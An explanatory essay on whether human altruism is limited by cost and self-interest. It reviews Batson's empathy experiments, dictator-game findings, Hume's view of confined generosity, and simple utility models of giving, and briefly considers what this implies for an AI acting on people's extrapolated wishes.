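# Is human altruism limited by self-interest and cost?

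## What does it mean to say that altruism is limited?

Altruism, in the everyday sense, is helping other people at some cost to oneself. People give money to charity, volunteer, and occasionally donate a kidney to a stranger, but most of them do less than they could. A person who gives two hundred dollars a year to famine relief could often give two thousand. Economists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers have all studied where people stop and why, though they do not all mean the same thing by "altruism". The French philosopher Auguste Comte popularized "altruisme" in the nineteenth century, from the Italian *altrui*, "of or to others", and used it for instincts and motives. Within a few decades, as *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires* (Mendonca Junior, 2023) recounts, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer was applying it to bodily processes that involve no mind. "Limited"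 is also ambiguous, so both words need to be defined before the claim can be tested against evidence.

### Behaviour, motive and warm glow

Altruistic behaviour is acting at a cost to oneself to benefit another, whatever the motive. The relevant cost is the one the helper expects. In New York, a construction worker named Wesley Autrey threw himself over a stranger who had fallen onto the subway tracks and held him down between the rails while a train came in. Autrey later received a $10,000 cheque from Donald Trump, but Mendonca Junior points out that a reward Autrey could not have foreseen does not make the act less altruistic.

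On the usual philosophical account, a motive is altruistic when the ultimate desire behind the act is for someone else's welfare. An ultimate desire is one that a person has for its own sake, not as a means to something else, such as her own welfare. A desire that she has only as a means is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best. Her desire to go to Main Street is instrumental because she has it only because she thinks going there will get her the coffee.

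How much a person gives up for others does not reliably show how altruistic his motives are. A man might give away a tenth of his salary purely to impress his neighbours, which is altruistic behaviour from a selfish motive. Kraut's entry on altruism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who phones the box office so that another person can have the seat. He gains and loses nothing, but his motive may be entirely altruistic. Kraut argues that even a person who never does anything unless it is best for himself could have altruistic motives for much of what he does. He may sincerely want other people to do well, but his altruism would be extremely limited because he refuses to lose anything by it.

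Psychological egoism is the claim that every human act ultimately aims at the agent's own welfare. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. The egoist holds that Pam ultimately wanted some benefit for herself, whether she knew it or not. Since the claim covers all acts, a single counterexample would refute it, and the counterexample need not be altruistic. A person who wants revenge for its own sake, or who wants to do her duty for its own sake, is pursuing neither her own welfare nor anyone else's.

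Egoism is a much stronger claim than limited altruism. People who stop helping when it becomes too burdensome may still have cared about the person they were helping. In a long series of experiments on motives, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues offered participants the chance to take electric shocks in another student's place. Participants who felt sympathy mostly agreed, even when they were free to leave. But when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, sympathetic participants behaved as egoism predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this result is fully consistent with a genuine altruistic desire, provided that the desire to avoid severe pain was stronger. It is also consistent with egoism, so the point at which people stop helping is, on its own, weak evidence about why they helped before.

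Warm glow, the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving apart from the good the gift does, is hard to classify as either altruistic or egoistic. The economist James Andreoni included it in a formal model of charity. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) uses the term "impure altruism" for giving motivated by guilt, social pressure, sympathy or warm glow as well as concern for the cause. One way to distinguish these motives is to see how donors respond to other people's gifts. A donor who cares only about how much a food bank receives in total should give less when somebody else gives more, because the other person's money feeds people just as well. A donor who gives only for the glow has no reason to change her gift, since other people's donations don't give her that feeling. Warm glow makes a gift egoistic if the donor's ultimate desire is for her own pleasure,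 but not if she feels good because something she wanted for other people has come about.

Economists mostly leave open whether people value others' welfare for its own sake. Their "preference for altruism" is a willingness to trade one's own payoff for another's, and that willingness may be entirely instrumental. Biologists use the word differently. *Varieties of Altruism* (Kitcher, 2010) defines biological altruism as promoting another's expected reproductive success at an expected reproductive cost to oneself. A mother who loves her child for the child's sake has an altruistic motive, but her care is usually not biologically altruistic, because the child carries her genes forward.

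### Four things "limited" can mean

The mildest claim is that people help less when they have to give up more to do it. The same is true of nearly everything people want, and it would probably hold even for someone who cared about strangers as much as about herself, since she too would do better to help where it requires giving up less. So a drop in helping as the sacrifice grows does not by itself show selfishness.

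A different claim is that people give others' welfare less weight than their own. The weight determines how much someone else must gain to make up for one unit of loss to me. At a weight of 1, both people's welfare counts equally, and at 0, the other person's does not count at all.

People may also care about some beings and not others. Mendonca Junior uses the political theorist William Galston's distinction between personal altruism (family and friends), communal altruism (people like oneself) and cosmopolitan altruism (anyone at all). A father who would die for his daughter but feels nothing for a stranger's child puts a very high weight on very few people. Often concern declines gradually rather than stopping at a sharp boundary. People will give up less for someone the more distant that person is from them, which is called social discounting.

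Finally, concern for others may give way altogether above some cost, even in people who are generous below it. Batson's painful shocks seem to have exceeded such a limit, while Autrey's limit, if he had one, lay above a serious risk of death. The limit can take two forms. A person may refuse to help once each unit of benefit requires too much sacrifice, or once he has given up too much in total.

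Philosophers have already distinguished some of these claims. According to *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, Philip Kitcher treats altruism as having several dimensions, including how intensely a person responds to others and the range of others she responds to. But people often use one word for all of these claims, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The price of giving

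Telling them apart requires varying the cost of helping while holding the rest of the situation fixed. The dictator game is the simplest tool for this. One person receives some money and decides how much to share with another, usually anonymous, person who has no say in the split. The recipient also has no chance to retaliate, so the money shared cannot be part of a longer exchange between the two.

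In the standard game, the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given. Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied this rate in *Giving According to GARP*. They gave 176 economics students a series of budgets in tokens, where a token might be worth 1 point to the student who held it and 2 points to the stranger who received it. Each point was worth ten cents. The price of giving is the amount the giver forgoes for each unit the recipient receives, so in that example it is 0.5. Across the budgets it ranged from 0.25 to 4. Outside the laboratory, an employer who matches donations dollar for dollar cuts the price to 0.5.

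The price elasticity of giving is the percentage change in giving when its price changes by one per cent. "Giving" here can mean the amount the donor spends or the amount the recipient gets, and the two can change quite differently.

### Three shapes of preference

Suppose a person divides an income between himself and others. He spends *x* on himself, and others receive *y*. Three simple rules show how much the form of the limit matters.

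The fixed-share giver spends a tenth of his income on others at any price. The utility function 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* produces this behaviour. With an income of 1,000, he gives up 100, and others receive 100 at a price of 1 or 400 at a price of 0.25. His spending has a price elasticity of zero, while the amount others receive falls by about one per cent for each one per cent rise in price. A high price therefore never stops him from giving, but he never gives up more than a tenth of his income.

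The linear giver values a unit to others at 0.3 of a unit to himself, so his utility is *x* + 0.3*y*, where *x* is what he keeps and *y* is what others receive. At a price of 1, each unit he gives up provides one unit to others, which is worth 0.3 to him, so he gives nothing. At a price of 0.25, each unit he gives up provides four units to others, which are worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to him, so he gives everything. He switches at a price of 0.3, and below that price he sets no limit on the total he gives.

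The third giver's self-interest is satiable. His utility is √*x* + 0.025*y*, so each further unit he spends on himself adds less than the one before, while each unit he gives to others always adds 0.025. If he has 100, one more unit for himself adds about 0.05, twice as much as a unit to others. At 400 the two are equal, and at 10,000 a unit to others adds five times as much as a unit to himself. So at a price of 1 he keeps the first 400 and gives away the rest, which is 0 of 300, 600 of 1,000, and 999,600 (99.96%) of a million. At other prices he keeps 400 times the price squared, if he has that much.

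| Income | Price of giving | Fixed-share giver gives up | Linear giver gives up | Satiable giver gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 30 | 300 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 999,600 |

The linear and the satiable giver are hard to tell apart at an income of 300. Both keep everything when the price of giving is 1, and both give nearly everything when it is 0.25. The difference becomes clear only at larger incomes, where it is very large. This is a problem for experiments, because researchers can easily vary prices but can rarely make participants rich.

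The shapes are idealisations, though some people come close to one of them. Eleven of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students behaved like linear givers with a weight of 1 instead of 0.3. They gave everything when the price was below 1 and kept everything when it was above. They valued a stranger's payoff as much as their own and still gave nothing when giving was expensive, so a response to price is weak evidence of selfishness. Another 40 students kept everything at every price, and 25 always equalised the two payoffs, which matches none of the three shapes. The shape of the limit may well differ from person to person. The formulas also don't specify who is included in *y*, so any of these limits can be combined with a limit on whom people care about.

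### Hume's confined generosity

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this limit in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he argued that justice arises only from "the selfishness and confin'd generosity of men", together with the scarcity of the things they need. Possessions are easy to take, and benevolence to strangers is too weak to stop people from taking them. Self-interest stops them, once they see that everyone does better under a convention of leaving each other's property alone.

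Hume thought that few people love any other single person more than themselves, but that in almost everyone the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones. His evidence was that most heads of households spend the largest part of their fortune on their wives and their children's education. But this generosity is partial, because our concern is strongest for ourselves, weaker for relations and acquaintances, and weakest for strangers. Hume thought such partiality nearly as bad for a large society as outright selfishness, since it sets each family against the others. It also affects how people judge one another. They blame a man who cares for nobody outside his family, but they also blame one who puts a stranger before it.

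In the terms used above, Hume thought altruism was limited mostly by the weight people give to others' interests, which falls with distance. He also thought that the need for justice depends on both limited generosity and scarcity. If either human benevolence or the bounty of nature increased far enough, he wrote, justice would become useless, as nobody needs property rules for air. Yet he called the appetite for acquiring goods for ourselves and our nearest friends "insatiable", so he thought people were unlike the satiable giver. The two remarks are consistent only if no plenty that people actually experience is enough to satisfy them, and Hume had never seen a society even as rich as present-day Scotland.

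### Why the limit matters for extrapolated wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up farther together and were more like the people we wish we were, in so far as those wishes agree (Yudkowsky, 2004). Working out what a person would want under those conditions is called extrapolation. Combining many people's wishes into one objective is called aggregation, and it raises difficulties of its own. Yudkowsky meant the AI to serve both the "human", which is what we are, and the "humane", which is what we wish we were. If people stop short of helping strangers because they are ill-informed, or because of traits they would gladly lose, extrapolation ought to move the limit. But if people would keep a limit even with more knowledge and reflection, an AI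 that faithfully followed their wishes would keep it too, while controlling far more than any donor has ever had to give. The shape of the limit would then matter as much as its existence. Out of a million units, at a price of 1, an AI acting for the fixed-share giver would spend 100,000 on others, one acting for the linear giver would spend nothing, and one acting for the satiable giver would spend all but 400.

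## Do people ever help others for the others' sake?

All three givers described above get some utility from what other people receive. A psychological egoist could accept the formulas as a description of how people behave, but hold that others' gains matter to the giver only as a means to something he wants for himself, such as praise or relief from guilt. Whether the egoist is right affects how the giver will act in new situations. For example, someone who helps to get rid of an unpleasant feeling will be just as satisfied if he can get rid of it by looking away.

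### Butler's argument

A common argument for egoism is that helping usually feels good, so perhaps people help in order to feel good. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, answered this in a collection of sermons published in 1726. He pointed out that people enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because they have an appetite only for food. In the same way, a woman who is delighted that her friend has recovered from an illness must have wanted him to recover, since otherwise the news would not have pleased her. Her pleasure depends on a desire she already had, so it can't explain that desire.

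Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, distinguish the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure from the claim that pleasure is always the goal. Both are called hedonism, but only the second conflicts with altruism. It is a version of egoism, so it needs evidence of its own.

Butler refutes a bad argument for egoism without showing that egoism is false. His argument shows that the woman wanted her friend to recover, but not that she wanted this for its own sake. A shopkeeper who is pleased when customers come in must have wanted them to come, but he wanted them for their money. Likewise, the woman might have wanted her friend to recover so that she could stop worrying about him.

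### Elaine and the electric shocks

If one act serves two goals, you can't tell from seeing it once which goal the person was ultimately after. Batson and Shaw give the example of Suzie, a music lover who is unusually attentive to her rich colleague Frank one morning. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Now Frank knows she was after the concert, because her behaviour changed once she could go without him.

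Batson applied the same reasoning to helping. He used "empathy" for feelings directed at the person in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, and "personal distress" for being upset or alarmed oneself. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. The most popular egoistic alternative is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and people help to relieve their own discomfort. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century social philosopher, thought this was true even of saving a baby about to drop into a fire, because seeing it fall would hurt the rescuer. But people can also escape an unpleasant sight by leaving, so if Mandeville was right, those who can easily leave should help less, however much empathy they feel.

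In an experiment published in 1981, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. It was a scripted recording. Elaine was visibly uncomfortable, and said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching to take her place. Some students knew that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, while others knew they could leave. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different.

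When Elaine seemed different from them, 64% of the students who would have had to keep watching agreed to take the shocks, against 18% of those who were free to leave. When she seemed similar, 82% of those who would have had to keep watching agreed, and 91% of those who were free to leave. Students who felt little empathy mostly left if they could, as Mandeville would have expected, but most of those who felt a lot of empathy agreed to take the shocks even when they could leave.

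The groups were small, and similarity might affect more than empathy. But Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of making escape easy and with a different person in need. The more serious objection, from the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein, is that leaving the room may not end the distress. Few people would expect to feel fine after walking away from their mother in pain. If students with high empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine, helping was the only way to feel better, and an egoist would have helped too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim, as well as to stop seeing the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed they could easily stop thinking about the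 victim.

### When taking her place was painful

In most of these experiments the shocks were uncomfortable but no worse. The exception was the 1983 study mentioned earlier, in which Batson and his colleagues told participants that if they took the other student's place, they would receive the highest of four levels of shock, "clearly painful but not harmful". Participants who reported considerable empathy behaved much as distressed people had in the experiments with milder shocks. They tended to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and to leave if they could.

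An altruist who wanted even more to avoid severe pain could have done the same. Suppose a participant would accept up to 5 units of pain for the other student's sake, and 3 more to avoid having to keep watching that student suffer. If the shocks cause 4 units of pain, her concern for the student is enough by itself, and she helps whether or not she can leave. If they cause 7, her concern isn't enough, so she leaves if she can. If she has to keep watching, she takes the shocks, because the two motives together would lead her to accept up to 8 units. Her concern for the other student is equally strong in every case. Batson and Shaw assume that motives add up in this way when their goals are compatible.

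A participant who has no concern for the other student might still hate watching the shocks so much that she would accept 8 units of pain to avoid it. If helping means 7 units of pain, she does exactly what the altruist does. The two differ only when the shocks are mild and they are free to leave, because the altruist then helps and the egoist leaves. We therefore need the experiments with milder shocks to interpret the 1983 result, since anyone who studied only help that required a large sacrifice could easily conclude that nobody is altruistic.

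The arithmetic also assumes that concern stays constant as the cost of helping rises, which may be wrong. The prospect of severe pain might make people stop feeling for the other student at all. If their concern were only outweighed, they would still be glad to see someone else step in, and would still accept a smaller cost themselves. The 1983 design can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Batson and Shaw allow for both. On their account, even an altruistically motivated person looks for the least costly way to relieve the need, and does nothing if every way costs too much. Her altruistic motive should then slowly fade, or she may remove it herself by denying that the other person needs help or by thinking less of that person. High costs may therefore give people a reason to get rid of their concern, as well as stopping them from acting on it.

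We also can't tell what kind of limit the painful shocks reached. If participants assumed that the other student felt the same pain they would, stronger shocks increased both the benefit of helping and the sacrifice it required. The linear giver, who responds only to the ratio between the two, would have no reason to change her mind, so the result would suggest a limit on the total sacrifice. If participants thought that only their own pain had increased, the result could equally come from a fixed weight on other people's welfare. A single study based on self-reported feelings can't settle much about the shape of the limit, but it does show that a motive can be strong enough to make people help when they could easily leave, yet too weak to make them help when the shocks are painful.

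### Guilt, praise and sadness

People can have selfish reasons to help other than relief from an unpleasant sight. By 1991 psychologists had run more than twenty experiments testing selfish explanations for helping, and Batson and Shaw report that the results consistently fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis better than any of them.

Fultz and colleagues (1986) ran experiments to test whether people who feel empathy help because they are afraid of what others will think if they refuse. Participants read notes from a lonely student called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused, and others believed that nobody would. High empathy led to more helping in both cases.

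People may also help to avoid feeling guilty, a motive that is harder to remove in a laboratory. One of Batson's experiments offered participants the chance to take another student's shocks if they first passed a qualifying test. When participants were told that most students failed the test, those who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer, make little effort and fail without feeling guilty. Participants with little empathy did perform worse when the standard was hard than when it was easy, whereas those with high empathy performed better when it was hard.

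Another experiment tested whether people help for the warm glow, the satisfaction of being the rescuer. Participants expected to be able to save someone from shocks, and some then learned that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. This news should have disappointed anyone who wanted that satisfaction. But the moods of participants with high empathy improved about as much as if they had done the rescuing themselves. They felt worse only when the shocks were still going to happen.

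Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If he was right, people who expect their mood to improve anyway should have less reason to help. Cialdini and Mark Schaller tested this in 1988 and found weak support. The amount of help participants offered fitted the sadness explanation better, but the result was statistically significant only in an analysis, chosen afterwards, that took account of the time of the semester. The share of participants who helped at all fitted the altruistic explanation, that empathic people help for the other person's sake, at least as well. Batson's group found in two similar experiments that empathic people helped even when they expected to feel better anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness explanation is probably wrong, though they were parties to the dispute and admit that they might be mistaken.

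### Where the self ends

Cialdini and his colleagues raised a deeper objection in 1997, arguing that people help because they feel at one with the other person. If I see you as part of myself, then helping you is a way of helping me, and the distinction between altruism and egoism no longer holds. To measure oneness, they asked participants to choose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles represented the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for it. They reported that in three studies oneness accounted for the helping, and empathy had no causal effect of its own.

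Batson's group replied that the studies had methodological faults, and found a clear effect of empathy in two experiments designed to avoid them. There is also a conceptual problem, because the helping would be egoistic only if the helper believed that she and the other person were literally one individual. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself because she will be the seventy-year-old who spends the money. But people who pick two heavily overlapping circles to describe a friendship don't mean that they and their friend are the same person. May has pointed out that someone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

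The circles probably do measure closeness, which is important. If closeness drives helping, people may care about others sincerely but very unequally. This would limit whom they help, but it wouldn't support egoism.

### What remains disputed

Batson argues for altruism by ruling out egoistic explanations, so his argument is weaker if he has left any out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a God who punishes those who fail to help, so they may fear punishment even when their decision is hidden from Janet and the experimenter. Nobody has systematically ruled out this kind of egoism.

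The case for altruism has other gaps, because some possible explanations of helping are neither egoistic nor altruistic. People might ultimately want to follow a moral principle or comply with their culture's norms, or they might help out of habit, with no ultimate desire involved. Batson himself wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against principles as ultimate goals. Any of these explanations would refute egoism without establishing altruism, so the evidence against egoism is stronger than the evidence for altruism.

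A preregistered study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 online participants, firmly supported the link between empathy and helping. That is reassuring given psychology's recent trouble with small samples, but egoists dispute the motive behind the helping, not the link itself.

Mendonca Junior argues that the debate is badly framed because defining altruism by ultimate desires makes the question virtually impossible to answer and altruism useless as a scientific notion. This seems too strong. Experiments can't test every possible selfish motive, but they have made several popular ones much less plausible, and researchers answer most questions about hidden causes this way.

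Evolutionary theory gives some independent reason to expect genuine concern for others. Predicting whether helping will benefit the helper requires estimates of kinship, the chance of a returned favour and the risk of punishment, among other things. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) argue in *The Ways of Altruism* that creatures often lack the information and computing power for this, so natural selection should favour shortcuts, including simple desires to help certain others in certain situations. A parent who just wants to soothe a crying baby does not need to make any of these estimates. Piccinini and Schulz also distinguish what a desire is for from how it arose. A child who learned to care about others because her parents rewarded her for it may now care about them sincerely, even though the rewards appealed to her self-interest.

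Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children about eighteen months old will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Children that young probably don't yet manage their reputations in any sophisticated way. But earlier rewards could have taught them to help, and these studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's do.

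### Flipping a coin and keeping the good task

In 1997 Batson and his colleagues published the first of a series of experiments on fairness, with much less flattering results. Each participant assigned one of two tasks to himself and the other to a participant he would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The experimenters suggested in the instructions that flipping a coin was a fair way to decide, and they provided a coin that the participant could flip in private if he wished.

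About half of the participants flipped the coin. Roughly nine in ten of those who did then gave themselves the good task, though fair flips would have given it to about half of them. They gave the other person the good task no more often than participants who didn't flip. In a later study the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin, so that nobody could decide afterwards what heads had meant, and the results hardly changed. But when participants made the decision in front of a mirror, they divided the good task about evenly between themselves and the other person. Batson called the motive moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifice that being moral requires.

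In a further version, participants could let the experimenter flip the coin, which left no room for cheating. When the worse task was merely dull, many were content with this. When it involved electric shocks, most were not, and many gave themselves the better task without pretending to be fair. As in the 1983 experiment with painful shocks, a motive that had governed people's behaviour gave way when they had more to lose by acting on it.

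These experiments are not direct evidence against the empathy-altruism hypothesis, because the participants had no particular reason to feel anything for the other person, and they gave up a principle, fairness, rather than concern for someone. But the experiments do weaken the case for taking generous behaviour at face value, since an observer who knew only that half the participants chose to flip the coin would have thought them much fairer than they were.

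### What people say about their motives

They also give a reason for caution about asking people why they help. Kyle Law, Seoyeon Bae and their colleagues recently did so using anonymous survey answers from almost a million people in more than 100 countries. As Nautilus reports in *People Really Want to Be Good*, most respondents put concern for others above benefits to themselves. They said they would rather leave a legacy of making a positive difference than of a strong reputation, and they valued benevolence above power or achievement. People in individualistic countries such as the United States gave more weight to others than people in more communal ones such as Japan.

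The team compared ordinary respondents with people who had donated an organ to a stranger and with members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most efficient ways of helping. Both groups scored much higher than the ordinary respondents. The researchers reasoned that the scores should have been similar if everyone had given the answers that sound best. This suggests that the surveys measure something real, though everyone may still exaggerate by a similar amount.

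The questions are also a poor test of ultimate desires. Wanting people to remember you for helping others is partly a wish about your own reputation. The survey of life goals grouped giving to the community with personal growth, which is not obviously a concern for anyone else. People can value benevolence highly but act on it only when doing so requires little sacrifice, as Batson's participants did.

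### If the motive is real but weak

The evidence probably means that people do sometimes want others to do well for the others' sake, but often put their own comfort first. The desire still matters. A person who won't take painful shocks for a stranger might gladly spare the stranger by pressing a button, because even a small concern can settle a choice when there is little reason against it. How much good a weak motive does therefore depends heavily on how much a person has to give up to act on it.

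Batson and Shaw observe that as long as no act had been shown to be altruistic, self-interest was the simplest explanation for every ambiguous case. That changes once some acts are known to be altruistic. An ordinary kindness, such as sitting up all night with a friend who has lost her job, can still be explained by self-interest, but there is no longer any special reason to prefer that explanation.

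The altruistic motive may be weaker outside the laboratory. Elaine's observers watched her suffer on a screen, and no one else was available to help her. Most people in need never come to a potential helper's attention in this way, and some potential helpers deliberately avoid seeing them. If empathy is the main source of altruistic motivation, then experiments that begin by arousing it probably show the motive near its strongest.

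## How much do people give when they could quietly keep the money?

The students in Batson's experiments could see that the shocks hurt Elaine. In the dictator game, nobody is in pain, and the dictator usually knows only that the recipient is another participant in another room. Most dictators still give something. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) traces the design to Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who in 1986 offered students a choice between splitting $20 evenly with another student and keeping $18 of it. Three-quarters chose the even split.

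### The average gift

The legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled 131 papers, all published by 2010, in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). Flage (2024) reports his main results in *Taking games*. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, but the amounts varied widely. Of all dictators, 36% gave nothing, about a sixth split the money evenly, and about one in twenty gave it all away. These figures imply that the 64% who gave something gave roughly 44% on average.

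Giving also depends on who gives, who receives and whether the money was earned. Engel found that older people gave more than students, and that dictators gave more to recipients who seemed deserving. In *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020) analysed data on 15,016 people and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men. Earning the money makes a much larger difference, so Engel's 28% mostly measures how people share a windfall. When Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators earn either $10 or $40 in a quiz and hid each person's decision even from the experimenter, 92% of those with $10 and 97% of those with $40 kept everything.

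Researchers who reanalysed Engel's data in 2022 corrected 286 standard errors and ten averages, and most of his conclusions still held. They also read the instructions for every experiment and found that three different procedures are called dictator games. In the standard one, half the participants divide money and the other half just receive it. In the interactive version, which Andreoni and Miller used, every participant gives to one person and receives from another. In the third, everyone decides as a dictator, and a random draw then picks whose decisions count.

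Average giving was lower in the interactive version, and it depended more on how much each unit given was worth to the recipient. One plausible reason is that everyone in that version starts with the same amount, so a person who gives half in the standard game to make the payoffs equal has no inequality to correct. If so, some of the giving behind Engel's average comes from a dislike of unequal outcomes, which isn't quite the same as wanting the recipient to do well.

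### When dictators may also take

List gave every student $5 and each dictator a further $5. In the ordinary game, dictators could give the recipient any part of the extra $5, and 71% gave something. Other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and only 35% of them gave. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, explains why this is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. Suppose a dictator has £10, her partner has £5, and she gives £2 because she likes a division of £8 and £7 best. She has already rejected keeping all £10 as too selfish. If she can now also take up to £3, she should like the new divisions, which leave her with more than £10, even less. So anyone who gives because she prefers the resulting division should still give. The three givers described at the start would also ignore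 the new options if they care only about how much they and the recipient end up with.

Bardsley tested this with British undergraduates at about the same time as List and got similar results. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) repeated the comparison with students in Brno.

| Experiment | Most a dictator could give | Most a dictator could take | Gave when taking was impossible | Gave when taking was possible | Share of giving that survived |
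|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | $5 | $1 | 71% | 35% | 49% |
| List | $5 | $5 | 71% | 10% | 14% |
| Bardsley, experiment 1 | £4 | £2 | 23% | 3% | 15% |
| Bardsley, experiment 2 | £7 | £2 | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| Abraham and Krčál | €8 | €3 | 64% | 42% | 66% |

The last column divides the share of dictators who gave when they could take by the share who gave when they couldn't. The groups were small, mostly around 30 people, and the drops in the last two rows fall just short of statistical significance. But the share who gave fell in every row, and Abraham and Krčál cite a replication by Cappelen and colleagues (2013) in which it fell from 74% to 34%. Giving also seems to fall less when only a small share of the options involve taking, though five comparisons are too few to establish that.

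Engel had reported that the option to take made no significant difference to giving. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) attributed this result to how he had coded the studies. In their own analysis, they confirmed most of his findings but found that the option substantially lowers giving.

In Bardsley's third experiment, dictators had £10 and their partners had £5. In one game, dictators could give up to £3, and 17 of 31 gave something. In the other, dictators could take up to £3 but couldn't give, and only 5 of 29 left their partner's money alone. Anyone who would give in the first game should be willing not to take in the second, but Bardsley estimates that 69% of givers would take. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 93%.

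These results are evidence against the theory that dictators have a fixed view of how the money should be divided, but they don't give much support to the theory that dictators are selfish either. In List's ordinary game, the most selfish choice was to give nothing, and dictators gave up $1.33 on average compared with that choice. When they could take $1, the most selfish choice was to take it, and they again gave up $1.33 on average. When they could take $5, they gave up $2.52. Selfish dictators would have given up nothing in any version. If the 71% who gave in the ordinary game had kept to the same division when they could take $5, the average would have been at least $4.87. The actual average of $2.52 was about halfway between these two predictions.

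One explanation is that people judge how kind an action is by comparing it with the meanest thing they could have done. Taking £1 may feel considerate when they could have taken £3, while giving nothing feels mean if it is the worst option. Bardsley leans towards the view that dictators are responding to the experiment itself. If they can only give or do nothing, the game seems to be about giving, and they may go along with that. List similarly suggests that the option to take changes which social norm people think applies.

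Abraham and Krčál found some support for List's view when they asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. The dictators guessed that recipients expected to gain about €1 when taking was impossible and to lose about 70 cents when it was possible. In other treatments, recipients chose whether to enter the game, which makes it more like a situation where someone asks for help. In those treatments, the share of dictators who gave fell only from 50% to 43% when taking became possible. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version of the game may be a steadier measure of altruism, but a direct test didn't show that the taking option had a smaller effect than when recipients had no choice about entering, so it's too early to rely on this.

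Ownership also affects whether people give or take. In List's last treatment, both players earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, and dictators could again take up to $5. Only 6% gave, but 66% neither gave nor took. These students mostly followed Hume's convention of leaving other people's property alone, although nobody would have punished them for taking it.

Flage's meta-analysis covers games in which the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator can only take it. Dictators leave the recipient 35.5% of the money in these games, compared with 27.5% when they start with it themselves. A reluctance to take what belongs to someone else probably explains the difference. Concern for how much the recipient ends up with can't explain it, because the possible outcomes are the same in both games. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*,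 found that dictators are also somewhat more generous when they divide a loss than when they divide a gain.

### Looking away and paying to leave

In the ordinary game, dictators know what their choice does to the recipient. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), tested what happens when dictators can avoid knowing. In one version, dictators could either take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave him $5. About 74% chose $5 each. In another version, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know which option gave the recipient $1 and which gave him $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button.

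More than two in five dictators didn't click. Among those whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only about 38% chose $5 each, roughly half the earlier share. Each share comes from fewer than twenty people. But the design is clever, because a dictator who wanted the recipient to do well had good reason to click: in half the cases, she would have learned that taking the $6 was also better for the recipient.

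The experiment has since been repeated many times. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice* (2023), combined the results for 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid knowing the consequences than when they were told. If the avoiders account for the whole drop, about two in five of them (15.6 out of 40) would have chosen generously if told, and the rest would have been selfish anyway. Some probably didn't click because they couldn't be bothered, which suggests weak concern but not self-deception. Participants who chose to find out were more generous than those who had no choice about knowing, as one would expect if the people who care most want to know.

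Bardsley doubts that the chance to avoid responsibility is the whole explanation. His dictators knew exactly whose money they were taking, and many took it anyway. Still, both effects may be real, with some people needing an excuse to be selfish and others only needing to learn that selfishness is an option.

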